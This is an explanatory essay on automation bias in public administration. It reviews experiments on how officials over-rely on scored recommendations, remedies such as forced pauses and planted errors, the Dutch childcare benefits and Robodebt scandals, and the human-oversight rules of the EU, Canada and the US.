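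An office could ask officials for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Reasons for rejections are worth keeping because they can show what a tool lacks, as the Swedish caseworkers' notes about clients' new jobs did. If officials accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations, giving a two-minute reason for each acceptance would take about 32 hours. Asking for reasons in a random fifth of acceptances would cut that to about six hours. Beck and colleagues tested the imbalance on crowdworkers but did not test this remedy. A rushed official may simply type "agree with score", so the form should ask for the document that supports the decision.

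### Recording a judgement first, and other forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think at the moment they decide. Doctors use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 crowdworkers.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but on a quarter of the questions its suggestion missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then revise. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no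 AI.

These are the shares who picked the right ingredient to remove. The researchers report the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from them:

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Suggestion after a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (a quarter) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (three quarters) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

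When the AI was wrong, the pauses more than tripled the share of right answers, and 48% of people followed the wrong suggestion, compared with 64% without a pause. People who paused still did much worse than those who had never seen a suggestion. The three kinds of pause didn't differ reliably from each other.

The pauses made no difference to overall accuracy, because they seem to have cost about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes the same drawback in this experiment. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, the two designs do equally well when:

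67p + 27(1 − p) = 72p + 8(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 79%. The pause helps overall when the tool is less accurate than this and hurts when it is more accurate. The threshold is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages. An office may still want the pause with a more accurate tool if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the problem looks milder in the average ratings. Participants rated the systems with forced pauses as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently were small enough to be due to chance.

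The researchers also warn that pauses mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively.

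Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a test with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had evaluated forcing functions as a defence against manipulation in longer chatbot conversations. The home-care official who argues with a chatbot about her ranking is therefore further from the tested conditions than one who reads a table.

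People may also stick to the answer they recorded. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. AI support improved their performance overall, but they were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors worse. Kahn and colleagues reminded the cadets of their first answer before letting them change it, which may partly explain why they so rarely did. Child welfare teams in Colorado also settled on a view before opening the score, and the score then changed almost nothing.

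These professionals showed less automation bias than the crowdworkers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same pattern across the studies it reviewed. Much of the evidence of automation bias comes from crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, while domain experts doing their usual work show little or none. The French recruiters are an important exception, because wrong advice from software raised their error rate on a familiar task. A forced pause would probably help them more than it would help the pathologists.

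Unlike a delay or a button, having officials record their own judgement first produces data on how often they defer to the tool. If an official's first choice differs from the tool's in 40 files and she switches to the tool's answer in 36 of them, her switching rate is 90%. That is a much better measure of deference than a 95% agreement rate, which mostly counts files where the two agreed from the start. Recording a judgement takes a few minutes per file, and she may write down a hasty guess to get past the screen and then defend it.

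### Explanations that are quicker to check than the task

Designers often add explanations hoping that people will spot bad reasoning. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an explanation with the AI's suggestion were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. That doesn't prove that the explanations did harm, because no group saw the suggestion without one. But *AI Watchdog* cites other research in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. One possible reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't read it.

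The same paper summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Under that account, a forced pause works by changing the effort involved.

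A simple example shows how little effort people may think a check is worth. Suppose an official believes that one ranking in ten is wrong and that reading the explanation would reveal half of the errors, and she would give up an hour to avoid proposing the wrong system. Reading the explanation is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes to her. She would read a sentence with a link to the right page but not a 20-page technical annex, even though an annex in her file would satisfy a rule that the tool must explain itself.

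The result also depends on the kind of error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the task's definitions, although those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. An explanation that points to a number's source would help with the first two kinds. It would help the home-care official less if the company's "low" risk came from its country's rating, because the score would match its source and she would have to know that the source was the wrong one.

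Incomplete explanations may help less than complete ones. *AI Watchdog* cites a test in which partial solutions reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. It also describes a tool that split a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made the result easier to check and steer. A weighted table can work the same way if users can open each total and see the points from every criterion.

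Few of these tests involved officials. Explanations had no reliable effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, but theirs gave them nothing to check.

### Showing doubt

A single score doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so a tool could show a range or a confidence level. Officials could then weigh the advice by how reliable it is.

When their simulated AI was uncertain, Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants its confidence as a percentage, along with the explanation. These participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation. The West Point cadets responded to a cruder signal, how well tested the adviser was, but members of the public hardly did. Reliability warnings plausibly help people who have learned how to use them. None of these experiments tested a range, and none included civil servants.

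A range is useful in a comparison tool even if it doesn't make anyone more sceptical. If each total in the ministry's table typically has an error of 4 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between 71 and 68 has a typical error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The company would then have about a 70% chance of really being ahead, which is more useful for the official to know than either total.

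The range can also mislead. If it comes from running a language model several times, it shows only how much the runs vary. An auditor's letter missing from one run is missing from all of them, so a narrow range would make the official more confident in the same mistake. Ranges may also make selective adherence easier, because an official who favours the neighbour's system can use overlapping ranges to justify choosing it.

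### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Officials can't defer to a recommendation if the tool doesn't make one. The best evidence from officials at work is a Kentucky study, in which judges became more lenient in marginal cases once recommendations accompanied the scores. Removing the recommendations and keeping the evidence would presumably undo some of that change, though the study doesn't establish which decisions were better.

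Withholding advice that is mostly good leads to more wrong decisions. In the experiment with meals, people without AI were right 42% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw a suggestion and explanation at once. By the same arithmetic as before, immediate suggestions gave more right answers than no AI if the AI was right more than about 56% of the time, although they misled nearly everyone when wrong. A ministry whose tool picks the best supplier nine times in ten would need a good reason to hide the tool's choice from officials.

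In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola summarises his experiments comparing forms of AI assistance. Assistance that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time than assistance that supported people's own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

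If that finding holds, short experiments will overstate the value of direct answers, because they measure the time saved and the right answers added but end before the habit forms. The article gives no figures, does not describe the participants, and reports only an association, so the format may not have caused the reliance. But the finding agrees with older evidence that people miss more errors when automation is constantly accurate. Spatola also reports that human expertise influenced his participants more than algorithmic expertise did, so the problem he describes can arise even when people don't prefer machines.

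The case for showing only evidence, without scores, is stronger for policies than for single cases, because policies have no record of right answers that could show the tool is trustworthy. The OECD's toolkit already leaves scores out. However, this design takes officials more time. Four options and six criteria make a table of 24 cells, and an official who has to combine them in her head may just choose the cheapest option. A compromise is to show the table first and the total after she has recorded a choice, which combines this design with a forced pause.

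### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Telling people that a tool makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the decision, takes almost no effort. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested both messages in *Check the box!* with 93 participants, nearly all students, who played recruiters.

Participants picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". A participant who copied a top five that included both overrated applicants would have got at most three picks right.

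All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another group also read that data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Whichever instructions they read, half the participants saw a dashboard with one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw one with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

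| Condition | Right picks out of 5, first job | Right picks out of 5, second job | Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |
| One overall score | 4.17 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Three ratings | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.05 |

The differences in correct picks could all have been due to chance. The warning did lead to some extra checking. For the first job, warned participants opened about 15 pages of detail on the applicants, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. For the second, they spent 32 seconds instead of 15 on transcripts of applicants' chatbot interviews. But the dashboard's errors could only be found on other pages, so this extra checking could not reveal them.

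The warning also made people more satisfied with their decisions without improving those decisions. For an office, that is worse than no effect, because an official who feels she has checked will defend her choice more firmly.

The reminder of responsibility changed neither checking nor quality, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they answer for how they decide than for the result. This fits their experiment poorly, because they had told the group to expect questions about its reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that participants in any experiment expect to be judged, so the reminder added little. If so, the null result is less informative about a real office. They cite earlier flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues in which making people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy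 did reduce automation bias.

The paper's summary recommends showing decision makers less aggregated data, but its results don't support this. People shown one overall score spent less time on the first screen (106 seconds against 181 for the first job). They still checked the details as much as the others did and made equally good choices.

The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because participants with basic instructions already got more than four out of five right, which left little room to improve. The researchers also removed four people who had worked unusually fast and were the most likely to have copied the dashboard. A warning might still help people who check less than these students did, but it is too weak to be an office's main safeguard.

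### Planted errors and random second reviews

An office can test whether its officials catch mistakes by planting errors in the tool's output. Planted errors can also train officials by letting them see the tool fail, and the office can use them to estimate how many real errors get through.

Studies disagree on whether seeing a system make errors early on leads people to rely on it less. Kupfer and colleagues describe laboratory experiments on process control, in which people who had experienced a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half saw three correct ones, but the two groups did not differ in how they handled the next seven. Beck and colleagues don't mention telling participants which suggestions had been wrong, so many may never have noticed. If that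 explains the disagreement, an office that plants an error has to reveal it soon afterwards.

As a measurement, planted errors allow an estimate of the mistakes nobody found:

all real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If an office plants 20 errors in a year and officials catch 12, their measured catch rate is 60%. If they also find 30 real errors, the total number of real errors is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, so they missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and the total anywhere from 37 to 83. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. This matters because, on Beck and colleagues' figures, an office that planted only wrong digits would conclude that its officials catch four errors in five.

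Planted errors take up officials' time and may reduce their goodwill, and one that reaches a real decision could harm somebody. They should go into copies of old files, or into live files only if software removes them before anyone signs. Spatola recommends a similar test of whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. Ugale argues that agencies' pilots and audits should cover how people use AI tools, and such a test would fit naturally there. These are proposals, whereas the process-control experiments tested the training effect, but outside government.

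A ministry that compares policies a few times a year makes too few comparisons to plant 20 errors in live work. It could instead keep a set of past comparisons, each with one false figure, and give the set to every new user of the tool.

Random second reviews measure errors in real files, including files where the official agreed with the tool. A second person decides each case without seeing the score or the first decision. In the example of the two offices with the same agreement rate, one makes 70 errors in 1,000 files and the other makes 140. Reviewing 50 files in each would turn up about 4 errors in one and 7 in the other, a difference that chance could easily hide. Reviewing 200 would turn up about 14 and 28, which would usually be enough to tell the offices apart.

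The second reviewer should not see the tool's answer. Kupfer and colleagues describe another flight simulation by Skitka's team, in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A colleague who reads the same ranking and countersigns the same proposal may therefore add very little. A review that starts from the raw file takes nearly as much staff time as the original decision, so reviewing a 20% sample of files adds about a fifth to the office's staff time. For a single policy choice, the office can give one other official the file without the tool's total and ask for her own ranking.

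### A comparison tool for the home-care official

None of these experiments used a comparison tool with weights and totals, so the proposals below are reasonable but untested extensions of the findings. Some have better support than others.

The official could set the weights before she knows which option is which. If she sees the names first, she can adjust the weights until her favourite wins, perhaps without noticing. The tool has to show her the ranges that the swing weights depend on, such as "delivery takes between 0 and 24 months", but it can hide the names and the individual ratings. The nearest test is Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which one group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion.

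Disguising the options works imperfectly when there are four, because officials can recognise the present system as the only one that could take no time to introduce. The disguise also fails when somebody adds an option late and changes the range of values on a criterion. The tool should then show the official her old weight for that criterion and ask her to reconsider only that one. This probably adds 15 minutes to a two-hour task.

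The tool could also show the break-even weight beside each total, such as "C leads only if criterion 2 has more than 60.3% of the weight". An official can check that quickly, but would have to redo the table to check the total. The five studies on explanations give this some indirect support, because explanations helped when checking was easier than doing the task.

A break-even rating would help her even more with the auditor's letter:

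break-even change = gap between totals ÷ weight of the criterion

If governance has 20% of the weight and is rated on a fixed scale, the company loses its 3-point lead over the neighbour when its governance rating drops by 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 points. If the tool derives that rating from four risk levels, the levels are about 33 points apart. The table could therefore include the note "one level worse on governance puts the neighbour first", which would give officials a reason to look for the letter.

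These figures cover one change at a time, but two small errors, each below its own threshold, can together reverse the order of the options. A tool that shows 24 thresholds will also make the two that matter hard to find, so it should show the smallest changes first.

The software should flag a near-tie when the gap between two totals is smaller than their likely error. It could give both options the same rank and ask the official which difference between them matters most. A flag alone may achieve little, since the closest test, the confidence message in the experiment with meals, did not help. Replacing the ranked order is a stronger step than labelling it. Kupfer and colleagues mention a review of clinical systems in which a recommendation's prominence on the screen affected automation bias, which is a reason to list the options alphabetically until the official has recorded her own choice.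 The threshold for a tie should also be justified, because whoever sets it at 5 points rather than 2 decides which options are treated as tied.

The tool could log every change to a weight, a rating or the list of options, with the time and a short reason. A reviewer could see, for example, that the weight on cost went from 30% to 45% one minute after the company dropped to second place. The log is unlikely to make anyone more careful on its own, if the reminder of responsibility is a guide. But it would let someone else check the decision and let the office measure how far its officials move towards the tool's default weights.

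Logging could also discourage officials from testing different weights, which a comparison tool is meant to support. An official who tries ten sets of weights to see whether the ranking is stable will leave the same log as one who tries ten sets to get the answer she wants. The tool can separate the two uses by giving officials a scratch copy, which it doesn't record, and a version for the file, where each change to a weight needs a reason. Officials should have to give a reason whether the change keeps the top option first or moves it down. Otherwise they could avoid giving reasons by agreeing with the tool's top choice.

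## Who answers when a scored recommendation is wrong?

A log is useful only if somebody reads it and somebody else has to answer for what it contains. Two welfare scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, show how hard it can be to decide who should answer. In both, software singled people out and officials let the results stand. Automation bias explains at most part of the damage, though, because the official inquiries describe harsh or unlawful rules that would have caused much of it even if every official had distrusted the software.

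### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards. Parents on low incomes can receive up to 96% of their costs and pay the rest themselves. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which she has to pay €400. If she mistakenly paid only €300, the administration would set her benefit at zero and reclaim the full €9,600 under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach.

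*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, traces much of this to the law. In 2004, a state advisory body recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because an office making so many payments should run like a machine. If the office suspected malice or gross negligence, it also refused a personal repayment plan, so the mother would have to repay €400 a month for two years. The administrative courts upheld the "all or nothing" rule until October 2019.

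The software came into use in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, describes a model trained on past correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, and people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The administration approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The data protection authority later fined the administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

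Officials who received a high-scoring file got no explanation for the score, yet they could label the applicant a fraudster. We would expect automation bias here, because the officials had a warning but no stated reasons that they could check. Nobody seems to have published how often officials cleared the files they received, so we don't know how far they deferred to the score. The administration could have tested this by giving copies of the same closed files to two groups of officials and telling only one group that the model had selected them.

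The parliamentary inquiry couldn't fill this gap because its terms of reference excluded the role of lower-ranking officials and the use of risk profiles that included nationality.

Even a sceptical official would have had to apply the "all or nothing" rule. The model still mattered because it determined who was checked. Small errors were common. According to a project proposal at the social affairs ministry, most childminder centres had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets. Suppose that 60% of families in both groups have a small error in their papers, and that the office checks 20% of non-Dutch applicants and 5% of Dutch ones. Then 12% of the non-Dutch families and 3% of the Dutch families must repay everything, even if an official reads every selected file carefully.

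Officials also caused harm without the model. When they suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, they stopped payments to all parents who used it before investigating them individually. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, though the alert did not concern at least 97% of them. People decided that nationality was grounds for suspicion, although software ran the search. The tax administration also received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing incorrect payments, which gave managers a financial reason to find errors.

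Parents then had to prove their innocence. Amnesty International reports that the office asked for more evidence but consistently refused to explain which information was wrong or missing. The two ministers responsible for the tax administration's work on benefits between 2013 and 2017 told the inquiry they had not known how the office was treating parents. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), spread the responsibility more widely, blaming the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It concludes that the legislature made individual citizens carry the risks of complicated rules, and that agencies worsened the harm by sharing risk scores without evidence to support them. The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place. In May 2026 a state commission urged the government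 to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on each fortnight's income.

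Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the other 13 she earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit drops by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. The formula then reduces her benefit by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights, producing a debt of A$5,850 that she does not owe.

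The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that income averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the rules on calculating income. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims and quotes the Commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

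Automation bias explains very little of this, because for many debts the scheme had removed the step in which an official weighed a recommendation against other evidence. The burden of proof moved to the people who received the notices, who might have to find five-year-old payslips to disprove a debt from 2010–11.

Officials also knew about the legal problem before the scheme existed. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, in January and February 2015 the department responsible for welfare policy repeatedly told the department developing the scheme that the scheme might need a change in the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading.

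Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the Robodebt scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Senior people who ignored such warnings were protecting a policy and its expected savings, and may never have looked at an automated recommendation.

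Frontline staff may have had little room to help. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes testimony, apparently from a parliamentary committee's report, about a woman who received automated calls from the welfare agency's debt collectors. Staff told her representative that the calls "can't be overridden" and that they could only reduce the repayment. This is one account, and it may not concern Robodebt itself, but an official in that position cannot override the calls, however sceptical she is.

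A human check on Robodebt would have helped only if the official could reject income averaging as a method, or had to get the payslips before raising a debt. An official who had to apply averaging by hand would have calculated the same A$5,850. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which is therefore only partly right.

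### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that name automation bias. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

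The Act's high-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or to reclaim them. The Dutch model would probably qualify, and so would an AI system that helped the home-care ministry assess applications. Robodebt, the larger of the two scandals, might not, because the Act doesn't cover simple rules that people wrote in full and, as Sun notes, Robodebt was not technically AI.

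These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponing the high-risk duties took effect in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard if an office can meet it with a warning on the screen. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors made participants more satisfied with their choices but did not improve those choices. "Effectively" sets a higher standard, which a regulator could test by giving officials files with planted errors and counting how many they catch. If they catch one in ten, the oversight is hard to call effective, whatever training the officials have had.

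The Act also exempts a system used for one of the listed purposes from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals. Without that limit, the Dutch tax administration could have argued that its model only selected files for officials to read.

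### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorises such decisions and includes safeguards. The word "solely" seems to let an office avoid the rule by having an official approve every result.

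In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that supply scores to avoid responsibility for decisions based on them. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to answer for the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because one organisation calculated the score and another refused the loan.

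Under the ruling, what people do with a score they receive matters legally. The case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, but the EU's data protection authorities advise that human involvement must also be more than a token gesture when an organisation uses its own tool. The person reviewing the result must have the authority and competence to change it.

A high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that officials draw strongly on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 95% of them without the score, because they have no income, the score changes few decisions. If it would have refused only 40%, the score accounts for most of the refusals. Courts would need evidence of what people decide unaided, such as the judgements officials record during a forced pause before they see the score.

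Caseworkers at the Swedish employment service usually followed their decision-support tool's recommendations that a person search for work alone, but rejected more than half of its recommendations to offer a programme. A court might find that they draw strongly on the first kind of recommendation but not on the second.

The ruling may also discourage offices from measuring how often their officials switch to the tool's answer, because the figure could prove a violation. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every office to take this measurement, so that having no figures would be worse for an office than having bad ones.

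### Canada's named official

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision. The amount of human involvement required depends on the risk level. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene.

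The level comes from the department's own questionnaire, so a low score, like the employment insurance system's, removes the requirement to involve a person.

The directive states more clearly than the other rules who is responsible. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assigns the duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to another person the head of the department names. That person has to complete the assessment, test for bias, consult lawyers from the start, train staff, tell clients how to challenge a decision and publish information on whether the system is effective. Failing to carry out any of these duties can lead to consequences under the law on government finances.

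The directive puts responsibility on someone with the power to change the system, which the caseworker who signs individual decisions usually doesn't have. It is less clear how well this works, because the directive doesn't require anyone to test whether the people at the intervention points notice errors.

### The American label

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to have safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, agencies must test these tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who use them. People harmed by a tool must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.

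Some uses, such as medical devices and biometric identification, count as high-impact by default under the memo. An agency may decide that one of these uses doesn't meet the definition if it records the decision. Its chief AI officer can also waive individual safeguards.

The main difference between these rules is what happens when an official has the last word:

| Rule | What it covers | If an official makes the final decision |
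|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI for listed purposes, such as benefit claims | Still applies, unless the tool has no material influence on the outcome and doesn't profile people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person that rest solely on automation | Doesn't apply, unless the human involvement is a token or the official draws strongly on a score |
| Canada's directive | Any system that makes or supports a decision about a client | Still applies |
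| US memorandum | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency judges whether it applies |

None of these rules covers the home-care official's table, because it compares four ways of running a service and makes no decision about a person's benefits. The rules would apply only to the system the ministry eventually chose, and only if that system helped decide claims.

### Two uses out of nearly 450

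FedScoop compared how agencies applied the high-impact label in their 2025 AI inventories. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 uses of AI and gave two of them the label. The share of uses with the label was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024, about 16% of uses across the government had an earlier version of the label. At that rate, HHS would have labelled about 72.

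HHS may not have mislabelled anything, because an agency's percentage also depends on what else it lists. A department with hundreds of tools for writing emails or searching the scientific literature would have a low percentage. NASA labelled one use out of 425 as high-impact, which seems less surprising for an agency that makes few decisions about individuals. HHS's percentage is harder to explain this way, because the memo presumes that uses with a significant effect on human health are high-impact.

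One HHS office looks after children who arrive in the country alone or whom the authorities have separated from their parents. It had a tool for sorting a backlog of safety reports about children who had left its care. The tool's entry in the department's 2024 inventory included recommendations on which reports to handle first, and the department labelled the tool as affecting rights or safety. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry without the label, which describes a tool that extracts facts from the reports and checks whether they are complete, and doesn't mention priorities.

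The new label may be correct if the office removed the ranking from the tool, but if only the description changed, software could still put a child's report at the bottom of the queue. Readers of the inventory can't tell which happened, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

Another planned tool would "do the first cut at scoring" essays by applicants for nursing scholarships. The department didn't presume this tool to be high-impact. But if reviewers read only the essays that pass the first cut, they will never see a good essay that the tool scored badly, and the tool's score will be the only basis for the decision on that applicant.

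### Does human review take a tool off the list?

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses Homeland Security of avoiding the label for some of its immigration enforcement tools by pointing to the people who review their output. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, writes in a personal capacity. Froude argues that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it, so a human check doesn't stop the output from being a basis for the decision.

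That argument is too broad. A search engine also influences its users, and a label that applied to every influence would cover nearly every tool, so agencies could not focus their safeguards. Tools also vary in how much they influence decisions, and the child welfare teams in Colorado almost never changed a decision because of a score.

A better objection is that the memo refers to "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. An agency therefore has to show that the tool's output was a minor part of what an officer relied on, not just that she also used her judgement.

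Froude's best example is a surveillance tower on the border that detects moving objects, estimates whether they are people and alerts agents. DHS argues that the tower "merely alerts" them. An agent who receives an alert can look at the image and decide that it shows a cow. But agents can't watch the whole border, so they have nothing to review when the tower sends no alert, and its alerts largely determine where they go. DHS's defence is therefore reasonable for false alarms but weak as a description of how the agency chooses where to send agents.

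An outside auditor could settle many of these disputes by sampling tools that an agency had presumed high-impact and then removed from the category. For each tool, the auditor would compare the decisions officials made with and without its output. If half the decisions changed, it would be hard to argue that the output was a minor consideration.

### Can people do the overseeing?

Ben Green, a US researcher on algorithms in government, argues that the problem is more basic than evasion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and found two faults. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting and overriding wrong advice. The policies also make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the tool.

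The results for the French recruiters, and for most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues, support Green's first claim, that people can't oversee algorithms. But a tenth of the judges in that study beat the algorithm, and hotline workers in Allegheny County coped with faulty scores. The claim is therefore too strong, though an office can't assume that its own staff are among those who can.

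His second claim is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't promise human oversight. One court case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), fits it well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, partly because the score would not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings about the score's limits. The court trusted judges to discount a misleading score, which Green doubts they can do.

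In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its designers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

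The two welfare scandals fit her theory only in part. Ministers and senior officials faced most of the public questions, and the Dutch inquiry's remit did not cover lower-ranking staff. The harm fell on claimants, who in welfare can be the people closest to the machine. Dutch parents had to repay money because of errors in a system they hadn't designed, and Australians had to disprove debts calculated by a formula.

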